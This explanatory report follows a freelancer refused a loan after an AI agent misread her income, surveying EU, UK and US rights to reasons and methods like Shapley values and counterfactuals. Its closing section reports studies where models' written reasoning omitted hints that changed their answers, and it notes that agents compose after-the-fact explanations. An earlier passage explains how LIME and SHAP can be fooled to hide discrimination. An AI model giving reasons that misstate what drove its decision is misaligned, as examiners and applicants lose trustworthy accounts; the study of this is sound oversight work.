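> We would have approved your loan if your monthly income had been $3,800 instead of $2,400.

The applicant would see the mistake at once. An American notice, by contrast, could lawfully say only "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The words "actually applied" also require the bank to explain its decision faithfully, so it couldn't blame her late payments alone.

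The CJEU didn't give CK everything on the expert's list. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't decide in advance that trade secrets always come first, as an Austrian provision generally did. This is a reasonable compromise because it stops companies from simply refusing to explain, while keeping their formulas from competitors who pose as customers. But the applicant may have to trust an official to check the explanation for her.

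The procedure is slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court had decided in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

### When an officer signs without looking

The right to contest a decision under Article 22 and the right CK won to an explanation apply only when the decision is solely automated. Our loan officer signed the freelancer's refusal, so the bank will say that a person decided.

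An officer's signature alone shouldn't be enough to remove these rights. In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities advised that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who approves forty memos a day without opening the bank statements doesn't meet that standard. If the officer opened the freelancer's statements but overlooked the wrong figure, the review probably does meet it, and the freelancer would then lose these rights even though the same error decided the loan.

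The harder problem is proving how much the officer contributed to the decision. The applicant sees a letter from the bank, perhaps with a name at the bottom, and can't tell whether he spent ten seconds or ten minutes on her file. The GDPR requires the bank to be able to show that it complies, but the data protection authority must open an investigation before it can demand the bank's records. If they show that the officer never corrects the agent's figures, his part in the decision looks like a formality.

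### Two fines in Germany

German regulators have fined lenders in clearer cases, where nobody had looked at the application. On May 31, 2023, the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. An algorithm had rejected a man's online credit card application although he had a high, regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but wouldn't say what had counted against him. According to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*, Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

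Hamburg's authority announced a similar fine of €492,000 in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), against a financial company that had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and hadn't properly answered their requests for reasons. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the company replied with boilerplate.

In both cases, the applicants had good credit on paper, so they had reason to suspect an error and keep asking. The freelancer has two late payments and an irregular income, and might well accept a vague answer. The regulators fined the companies for explaining their decisions badly, not for refusing the wrong people. A fine goes to the state and doesn't reverse a refusal. The amounts were small next to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they probably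 exceed what it would cost a lender to write a few adequate explanations.

### The new right to a review

Article 18 of the EU's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if an officer signs the decision. The freelancer's assessment involved both an agent and a scoring model, so Article 18 applies however carefully the officer read the memo. *Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a guide for lenders, mistakenly limits the Article 18 right to rejections based "solely" on automated processing, which is the GDPR's test.

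Under Article 18, she can demand human intervention from the lender, which includes the right to:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- give the lender her own point of view
- ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan

When the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay, disclose that the assessment used automated processing, and explain these rights and how to contest the decision. She gets notice, reasons and somebody who must listen, which is most of what Kaminski and Urban ask for. But the directive doesn't say when that person has to change the result.

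It does offer her a ground for the challenge. Lenders must base the assessment on "relevant and accurate information" about income and expenses, verify it appropriately, and keep a record of it. An assessment that used $2,400 was inaccurate, whatever the lending policy says about late payments. She could write to the bank:

> Please send me the personal data you used to assess my loan application, including the monthly income you recorded and the document it came from. Please also explain how automated processing affected your decision and what would have led to a different one. I earn about $4,200 a month and enclose my bank statements. If you recorded a different figure, please correct it and have a person review the assessment and the refusal.

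The first sentence uses the GDPR's right of access, and the request for a correction uses Article 16. The rest relies on the directive. The bank would have to answer all of it, but it wouldn't have to lend. The directive sets no deadline for the review, doesn't require a different officer to carry it out, and leaves open what should happen if he still prefers to refuse her over the late payments. (How often reviewers change decisions is a separate question.)

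Lenders can object to the cost. The directive covers loans of up to €100,000, has no lower limit, and now includes many "buy now, pay later" purchases. Even a short review could cost more than a shop earns from letting someone pay for a €60 jacket next month. Austria's retail association, in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), welcomed protection against excessive debt but warned of high bureaucratic costs. Unlike Colorado, the EU doesn't limit the right to cases where a review is commercially reasonable. This is better for the freelancer, but it probably encourages sellers to automate as much of the review as they think the law allows.

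The directive also treats people and machines differently in a way that is hard to defend. If a loan officer had added up the applicant's deposits by hand and got $2,400, she would have no right to an explanation or review under Article 18. The bank would only have to tell her promptly that it had refused her application. She could still use the GDPR to get the figure and have it corrected, as long as the officer had put it in her file.

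### Which countries have enacted it?

Unlike a regulation such as the GDPR, an EU directive binds member states to achieve a result and takes effect through their national laws, according to the Library of Congress's *European Union* (2023). Member states had to pass those laws by November 20, 2025, and apply them from November 20, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

Most member states were late, and in January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists them. On October 1 the Commission sent a second warning to the 16 that still hadn't reported complete laws, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The 16 were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the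 Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. They had two months to comply before the Commission could take them to the CJEU and ask for financial penalties.

It can be hard to tell whether a country has finished enacting the directive. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France as having fully enacted it in September 2025, but in October the Commission included France among the countries that had not. France may have passed its law without satisfying the Commission that the law covers everything. Spain clearly missed the date the rules were due to start, as Qué! reported in *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

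The freelancer's options depend heavily on the country. Austria has passed a new consumer credit act, so in Vienna she could ask for the review. In Madrid she couldn't rely on the directive against a private bank, because Spain hasn't enacted it and an unenacted directive doesn't impose duties on private companies. A Spanish court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to sue the Spanish state for her loss, but neither is much use to someone who urgently needs to repair a roof. She would still have her rights under the GDPR, which needs no national law to take effect.

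Where the new right exists, it was only two weeks old in early December 2026, so there is no real evidence yet of how lenders respond to it.

### The AI Act and the "digital omnibus"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems have duties on data quality, records and human oversight, and lenders that use the systems have separate duties. These obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, according to the National Law Review.

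Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a loan officer made the final decision. But the article gives them no right to a review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already give them the same right to an explanation. For consumer loans, the credit directive usually gives applicants that right.

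The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the obligations that the EU postponed, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. But a lender could reply that no credit system legally counts as high-risk until the rules on high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. On that reading the right would be useless until then, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on it sooner.

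The freelancer and the bank may also disagree about whether the act covers the agent in her case. A system that only performs a preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, and the bank could say that the agent just prepares the file. But that exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things like a person's economic situation. An agent that decides which of her deposits count as income seems to do that, though one that only copies a total from a page might not.

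The AI Omnibus is part of a larger package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another part would amend the GDPR so that a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would settle a long-running argument in lenders' favour. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

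Another change in the same proposal might hurt the freelancer more. It would let organisations refuse requests for personal data from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. She wants to see the $2,400 figure so that she can get a loan, and a bank might call that another purpose. She could reply, with good reason, that checking the accuracy of data is a central purpose of data protection, but she would have to win that argument before she saw the figure. This change does not seem to have become law by December 2026.

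### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain has gone further in the direction the Commission proposed. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of the British GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These came into force on February 5, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The old rules still apply to decisions made before then.

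The old article prohibited solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new ones generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A British lender therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or ask for explicit consent. It must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, religion and trade union membership. These limits matter to a lender whose agent reads whole bank statements, because statements show union dues, payments to clinics and gifts to churches.

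The change is smaller than it sounds for an applicant whom a fully automated system has already refused, because she keeps the rights she would use. The main loss is the general prohibition, which let regulators stop a scoring system without waiting for individuals to complain.

The act also defines "solely", the weak word in the old law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This should help the freelancer if her officer only skimmed the memo. However, Kennedys points out in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* that ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. They could rule out token reviews or decide that a fairly light check is enough.

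British courts also don't have to follow CJEU judgments made after 2020, though they may consider them. An applicant in Britain therefore can't assume that a credit agency's score counts as a decision, as it did in SCHUFA, or that she can demand the kind of explanation CK won. The British GDPR retains the wording on "meaningful information" that the CJEU interpreted, so a British court could reach the same conclusion, but it could also prefer the narrower reading of Wachter and her colleagues.

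The credit directive doesn't apply in Britain. If the officer properly considered the freelancer's file, she has no equivalent right to a review there, and British lenders have no general duty like the American one to give every refused applicant specific reasons. She can still get the income figure and have it corrected. Since June 19, 2026, organisations have also had statutory duties on handling data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. A complaint about the $2,400 would qualify, but the bank could resolve it by correcting the data without reconsidering the loan.

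### If she borrows for her business

If the freelancer had borrowed $15,000 for business equipment, she would mostly have weaker rights in Europe, although she might have had stronger ones in California. The credit directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. The GDPR protects people whatever they want the money for, but not companies.

| Right | Roof loan | Equipment for her freelance work | Loan to a company she owns |
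|---|---|---|---|
| See and correct the income figure (GDPR, EU and Britain) | Yes | Yes | Only data about her personally |
| Contest the decision and have its logic explained (GDPR, EU) | Only if solely automated | Only if solely automated | Probably not |
| Contest the decision (Articles 22A to 22D, Britain) | Only without meaningful human involvement | Only without meaningful human involvement | Probably not |
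| Explanation and review (credit directive, EU) | Yes, where the country has enacted it | No | No |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86, EU) | Mostly redundant | Yes, probably from December 2027 | Probably not |

Article 86 of the AI Act is the most important provision for the equipment loan. If a loan officer properly read the applicant's file before refusing the loan, the decision isn't solely automated and the credit directive doesn't apply. Until Article 86 takes effect, she can find out that the bank recorded $2,400, but these EU laws give her no right to learn that the bank refused the loan because of this figure. Once it takes effect, she would be entitled to an explanation but not a review.

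If she applied through a company, she could demand even less, although the bank would probably still assess her personally. Banks that lend to very small companies often check the owner's own credit history and ask her to guarantee the debt. She could see and correct the personal data they used. But if the agent misread the company's bank statements, the GDPR generally wouldn't let her demand to see the wrong figure, because it would describe the company.

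## How are reasons drawn from a credit-scoring model?

Laws in the United States and Europe that entitle applicants to reasons assume that a lender can find out why its credit-scoring model refused someone. With an older points scorecard, an employee can work this out by hand. Newer models need a separate calculation, and the result depends on choices the lender makes, which the applicant rarely hears about.

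### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each of several factors and adds them up. To set the points, statisticians compare how common each factor was among past borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid. Suppose 30% of defaulters had used most of their credit limits, compared with 10% of those who repaid. High credit use was then three times as common among defaulters, and its "weight of evidence" is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1. The statisticians multiply this by a coefficient that allows for the other factors on the card, then convert the result into points.

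The weight does not depend on the rest of an applicant's record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses 85% of her credit limit. That figure has the same weight whether she has a fifteen-year history with no late payments or a two-year history with recent ones. This is crude, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

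Suppose a shop assistant applies for a car loan from a lender whose pass mark is 240.

| Factor | His points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 60 | 75 | 68 |
| Use of existing credit | 90 | 120 | 95 |
| Income stability | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 245 | 233 |

The applicant is 40 points short of the pass mark, and the lender has to choose the principal reasons to list in its notice. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B describes two methods. The lender can look for the factors on which he scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. By this measure, he is 30 points short on use of credit, 15 short on credit history and level on income stability, so use of credit is the top reason. Or the lender can compare him with the average for all applicants. He is then 20 points short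 on income stability, 8 on credit history and 5 on use of credit, so income stability is the top reason.

Both lists are lawful, and so is a list from any other method that produces results substantially similar to either. With only three factors, the lender could list them all, but a real scorecard may have a dozen or more, and a notice usually has room for four.

The first list is more useful to him. If he matched the applicants who just passed on the two factors it names, he would score 245 and get the loan. If he matched the average applicant on all three factors, he would score 233 and be refused again, because the average applicant at this lender fails. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, also favour a comparison near the cutoff. They argue that a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead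 of approving him, and that it should show him where he fell short. That seems right, but the rule lets the lender choose the comparison.

### Shapley values

Many newer credit-scoring models add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, a technique called gradient boosting. In such a model, high credit use can count heavily against someone with a two-year credit history but barely affect someone with a fifteen-year history, so it has no fixed point value. The lender needs a separate method to compute an explanation after the decision, known as a post-hoc explanation. One widely used method relies on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

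The lender starts with an applicant who passed and replaces her facts, one at a time, with those of the applicant it refused. At each step it notes how much the score changes. The order of the replacements can affect the result, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For a factor *j*, out of a set *N* of *n* factors, the formula is:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

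Here *v(S)* is the score when the factors in *S* have the refused applicant's values and the others have the successful applicant's. The term in square brackets is the change in score when the lender switches *j* after switching the factors in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those factors come before *j*. The values the formula gives for all the factors add up to the whole difference between the two applicants' scores.

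Our freelancer scored 0.73 with a recorded income of $2,400 and two late payments. If the two effects simply add up, someone who earns $4,200 and has no late payments scores 0.84. Income accounts for 0.09 of the 0.11 difference and the late payments account for 0.02, regardless of which the lender changes first. A notice based on these values would list income first and faithfully explain what the model did. But the lender still wouldn't learn that the $2,400 was wrong, because the calculation takes the inputs as given.

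#### When two factors interact

Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk when an applicant has both high credit use and a short credit history, but none when she has only one of them. If the lender switches the factors on one at a time, the second appears to add all 20 points. Each factor comes second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 20) / 2 = 10, even though changing either one would remove all 20 points.

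Suppose a different model adds 20 points if she has either problem or both. Whichever factor is counted first adds 20 and the other adds nothing, so each again has a Shapley value of 10.

| | Risk added only if both occur | Risk added if either occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each factor | 10 | 10 |
| Points removed by changing one | 20 | 0 |
| Points removed by changing both | 20 | 20 |

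Under the first model she should fix the easier problem, and under the second she has to fix both. The Shapley values are the same under both models, so she can't tell from them which advice applies.

Splitting the effect can also keep both factors out of the notice. If late payments add 15 points by themselves and recent credit applications add 12, a notice with two reasons would list those and leave out the two factors with 10 points each, although changing either of the omitted factors would help more than changing anything in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues work through a case like this and add that if the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, she would have no reason to check it.

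They were examining a method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices and that the bank later applied to patent. The method groups related facts into factors, compares the refused applicant with an approved one, and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. The argument for it is that dividing a joint effect avoids counting the same 20 points under two factors. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't clearly better, because under the second model it would give both factors zero. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the US rules that settles how to treat interactions.

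#### Compared with whom?

Shapley values also require the lender to choose a comparison group, as it did with the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this choice matters in a simulation for which they had written the true default formula. They ran it five times and explained 400 refusals each time. In one set of explanations, they compared each refused applicant with 50 people drawn at random from those who had only just passed. In another, they used the 50 people from the same group whom the model treated most like the applicant.

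Switching only the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula, with the comparison group fixed, changed it for 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason much more than errors in the model did.

One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, so his credit use contributed almost nothing to the gap (−0.07 out of about 1.75) and his missed payments accounted for all of it. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, his credit use contributed 1.14 and his missed payments 0.61. The researchers picked him because the change between groups was unusually large, so he isn't typical, but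 a lender could honestly send him either reason.

### What would have changed the decision?

An applicant who can get her loan by paying down a card probably doesn't care how the 20 points divide. A counterfactual explanation would be more useful to her, and the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that this kind of answer could be enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already proposed, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), that organisations should give one for every automated decision, good or bad. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000.

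Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change before applying again. A lender can produce one without understanding the inside of its model, by altering the inputs until the decision changes. The lender also doesn't have to disclose the model, which removes a common objection to giving explanations.

Normally the lender looks for the smallest change that would be enough for approval. Wachter and colleagues point out that the applicant might be unable to make that change, so they suggest offering several options. The shop assistant, who needs 40 more points, could get them all from lower credit use, or 30 from lower credit use and 10 from a better credit history.

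An explanation can tell a rejected applicant one way to get approved without telling her what has to change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and shows that nearly all existing methods belong to one family that produces sufficient reasons for individual cases. If a lender tells an applicant that a lower card balance would be enough, she still doesn't know whether she could keep the balance and change something else instead.

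### What can the applicant change?

A counterfactual explanation can be true but useless, such as "We would have approved you if you were ten years older." In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) studied whether people have recourse, meaning that they can alter a model's decision by changing things within their control. Their software works on linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results, much like a scorecard. It searches the changes a person could realistically make and either finds the easiest ones that lead to approval or proves that none exist.

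One study used data about 30,000 credit card customers to test whether people refused credit could change their result. It assumed that people could change their spending, payments and education, but not their age or past defaults. The study trained nine models of the same type, varying only how strongly the training favoured using few facts. All nine were about equally accurate, but some gave every refused person a route to approval, while others left some people with none.

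The routes also got harder. In one version, the typical person had to move at least 20 percentiles on some fact, such as from the middle of the population to the top 30%, and in another, at least 39. The researchers traced the missing routes to a single fact, whether the person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. If a developer replaced it with whether the person had defaulted *recently*, everyone would have a route. Developers who look only at accuracy would have no reason to notice the problem.

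In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on data that left out everyone under 35, because young adults often lack the credit history to appear in such data. Under this model, typical young adults needed a shift of at least 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on people of all ages.

Some of the changes the software found are strange. For one 28-year-old, they included raising credit use from 35.89% to 36.63% of the limit and making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. These changes correctly describe how the model calculates, but a lender that put them in a letter would be giving bad advice.

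Lawyers and computer scientists have listed what has to be true for such advice to work. According to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, both counterfactuals and the American list of principal reasons assume that:

- a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do
- the lender can compare the difficulty of different changes just by looking at its training data
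- the change matters only for this decision
- the model stays the same over time, has only two outcomes, and doesn't reverse direction (so that if some extra income helps, more doesn't hurt)

Real applicants will often run into these problems. The freelancer could raise her income by taking a salaried job, but then she would have been in that job for only a month. She could empty her savings to pay off her card, which would help with this loan but leave her nothing for the next leak. If she spends a year following the bank's advice, the bank may have replaced the model by then.

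Barocas and his co-authors also warn that these explanations give lenders unchecked power, because the lender decides which reasons or changes to mention. In a hypothetical example from Ustun and colleagues, one way to get approved is to open a savings account and a retirement account. A bank that offers both might be tempted to mention that option first. Listing every option would limit the bank's power to steer applicants, but it would also help outsiders reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

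### When the methods disagree

A Shapley value and a counterfactual explain different things, so they can differ without either being wrong. Disagreement is more worrying between methods meant to rank the same factors by importance. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 American data scientists about this, and 21 said they had often seen it. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against refusal under another.

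They then compared six methods on four datasets. One was LIME, which makes many altered copies of an application and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results near the original and reads off the formula's weights. Another was a version of SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. The other four measure how the model's output responds to very small changes in its inputs.

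The credit data covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 facts about each. The six methods disagreed more on this data than on data with seven facts about each criminal defendant, perhaps because more facts allow more rankings. They also disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining logistic regression, a simpler model. On the defendant data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders.

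The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen people who work with these tools and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the answers, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time. The group was small and looked at criminal justice data, and they weren't bank staff writing notices. But if a lender's staff chose this way, the reasons sent to an applicant could depend on which method a programmer prefers.

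*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models partly to make explanation methods agree, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. This might make notices more predictable, but two methods can agree and both miss what mattered in the decision.

Shanklin and colleagues offer a more convincing account. They rewrote eight existing tests of faithfulness in a common mathematical form and found that the tests check different claims. One common test removes the facts that an explanation names and checks whether the score changes. Another keeps only those facts and checks whether the score stays the same. Take an explanation that names only high credit use, and apply both tests to the two models in the interaction table:

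| Test | Risk added only if both occur | Risk added if either occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove high credit use: does the added risk go away? | Yes | No |
| Keep only high credit use: does the added risk remain? | No | Yes |

For each model, the explanation passes one test and fails the other, but which test it passes differs between the models. So it makes little sense to ask which test is correct in general. The lender has to decide what claim its notice makes, then use a test that checks that claim. It can even be legitimate for a factor's effect to change direction, as with the simulated applicant whose credit use went from slightly helpful to the leading reason against the applicant when the comparison group changed.

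This explains why methods applied honestly give different reasons, but an applicant contesting a refusal can't tell from a list of reasons alone which claim the lender was making or whom it compared her with. A lender could add the sentence "We compared you with applicants who were only just approved," though Regulation B doesn't require it.

### Explanations that hide the reason

A dishonest lender can exploit LIME and SHAP. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to fool both methods, and Krishna and colleagues cite that result as a reason for caution. Both methods feed a model altered applications, many of which look nothing like real ones. For example, an altered application might give a 22-year-old thirty years of credit history.

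A lender can hide discrimination with software that distinguishes real applications from the artificial ones used by the explanation method. The software evaluates real applications with a model that discriminates, for instance by sex, and artificial ones with a harmless model that uses something like the size of the loan. The explanation method relies mostly on the harmless model's answers, so sex may not appear among the main reasons even though it decides real cases.

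A lender would have to do this deliberately, which would be a reckless crime for a large bank, and an examiner who read the code might find it. It is easier to mislead people by running several legitimate methods and picking the list of reasons that looks best. If postcode ranks first with one comparison group and credit use ranks first with another, the lender can choose the second list and never mention the first. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of ambiguity lets companies pick explanations that are difficult to contest. An examiner could guard against this by asking when the lender chose its method and what other methods it tried.

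### Tests on credit models

Most research on disagreement used small public datasets. The largest independent test on American credit records came from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, working with two Stanford professors. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers trained several models, from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, on a representative sample of US consumers' credit records from 2009 to 2017. They then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom one of the models would have refused because it put their chance of default above 10%.

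Five technology companies used their own tools to name the four main drivers of each refusal, and the researchers added four free tools. Nobody knew the true drivers, so the researchers checked the answers indirectly in two ways:

- They found other applicants with similar values on the four named facts and checked whether the model would refuse them too.
- They improved the four facts and checked whether the predicted risk fell by more than it did when they improved random facts, or facts closely related to the named ones.

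Some tools did well on both tests, for both simple and complex models. Others did no better than picking facts at random. The good tools all used a version of SHAP and chose the facts that raised the predicted risk the most. The weaker ones used LIME, or chose the facts with the largest SHAP values in either direction. Using SHAP values in either direction is an odd way to explain a refusal, because it can list a fact in the applicant's favour as a reason against her. The weaker tools worked adequately on simple models but did poorly on complex ones.

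The good tools also mostly agreed with one another once the researchers grouped related facts. A complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools might each pick a different one. Most of the disagreement disappears when all three count as "late mortgage payments", and an applicant doesn't need to know which of them mattered. This result is more encouraging than the 2022 study's, and it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from looking at too fine a level of detail.

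The researchers then asked the companies to find each refused applicant a realistic path to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. This was a harder task, and US law doesn't require it. For the complex models, the paths usually failed unless the applicant made many changes or impractically big ones. Each fact has only a small effect in a model with hundreds of them, so fixing four barely changes the result. Changing groups of related facts worked better. An applicant whose notice gives four accurate reasons could therefore think that fixing those four things would get her approved, when it might not.

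Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they could compare tools with one another and with chance, but couldn't prove that any tool had found the real reasons. The company that supplied the data hid the names of some variables, so the researchers didn't test the step in which a lender turns a technical input into a phrase such as "late payments on existing credit". The tools date from 2023 or earlier. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard charity helped fund the study, although its finding that some commercial tools did no better than chance is unfavorable to the industry.

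Banks now seem to accept that they need to check their own explanation tools. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, published in April 2026 and based on discussions with banks, includes checking whether an explanation method is reliable in the setting where a lender uses it. It describes what banks do or might do, but doesn't report how many do it or what they found.

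### Should lenders use simpler models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original model would be the model, and nobody would need the original. People relying on the explanation don't know which cases it gets wrong. She also disputed that readable models are usually less accurate. In a 2018 competition using home equity loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, her team's readable model did about as well as the opaque ones.

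Her first argument works well against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler formula. It is weaker against exact Shapley values, which come from the lender's actual model. Sudjianto and Burakov grouped their facts into six factors, so they could calculate the values exactly with only 64 runs of the model for each comparison applicant. But an exact summary still leaves out information, as with the two models that both gave 10 points to each factor. Someone with a readable model could look up whether it adds risk when either problem is present or only when both are.

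Lenders reply that complex models are more accurate, and that accuracy benefits applicants as well as banks. FinRegLab reports that machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4% in its earlier simulations, at levels of risk that mainstream lenders might accept. At 2023 volumes, that would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. Getting a mortgage because of a better model helps an applicant much more than getting a clearer refusal letter.

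If those numbers are right, a ban on complex models would hurt many people without their knowing it. But 4% is the top of the range, and it comes from simulations. FinRegLab also presents machine learning as an improvement on traditional statistical models, while Rudin claims that carefully built readable models can perform as well as opaque ones. To answer her, a lender would need to build the best readable model it can and show how many applicants that model would refuse but the complex one would approve. If the difference is tiny, it is hard to see why applicants should accept vaguer reasons.

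There are also options in between. A developer can force a complex model to follow sensible rules, such as never lowering someone's score because she pays more of her bills on time. That would rule out advice like paying another bill 60 days late. FinRegLab mentions lenders that use machine learning only to take a second look at applications that a traditional model has declined. The complex model can get an applicant approved but can't be the only reason she is declined. The lender might still have to explain why she failed the second look too.

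A readable model wouldn't solve all of these problems. The shop assistant's scorecard is about as simple as a model can be, yet the lender could still choose between two top reasons. Ustun and colleagues found people with no route to approval under models that anyone could check with a calculator. A readable model would still have refused the freelancer, because no table of points covers the agent's reading of her bank statements.

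## When an AI agent explains its decision, is the explanation true?

The freelancer's AI agent, which produced the wrong income figure, has no stored reason to look up when an employee or an examiner types "Why did you refuse her?" It has to compose one, and it can return a clear, polite answer within seconds.

### Where the answer comes from

An agent's language model writes by calculating which word or word fragment is likely to follow the text so far, adding it, and repeating. In January, the model received the freelancer's bank statements and wrote $2,400. In March, when an examiner asks about the refusal, the bank's software sends the model whatever text the bank saved, followed by the question. The calculation that turned her deposits into $2,400 ended in January, and usually nobody recorded it.

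If the bundle includes the credit memo, the easiest answer for the model to give is "I recommended refusal because of two late card payments." If the bundle also includes the statements, the model may add up the deposits again and find the mistake. That would be useful, but the model could just as easily find a mistake that didn't affect the decision.

The answer is only one of the things an examiner might look at:

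| Evidence | When it arises | For the freelancer's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Before the decision | The working the model wrote out as it went through her statements |
| An answer to "why?" | After the decision | The agent's reply to the examiner in March |
| Measurements of internal activity | While the model runs | The numbers inside the model as it processed the page of deposits |

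A bank that says its agent "explains its decisions" could mean any of these, and they are not equally good evidence.

### Does the written reasoning show what mattered?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Because this text comes first, it could have caused the decision. To test whether the text is faithful, studies such as *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) change something in the question, check whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the text implies mattered.

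*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, or a pattern in where the right answers appeared in the worked examples. These features shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in the reasoning the models gave.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an examiner shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

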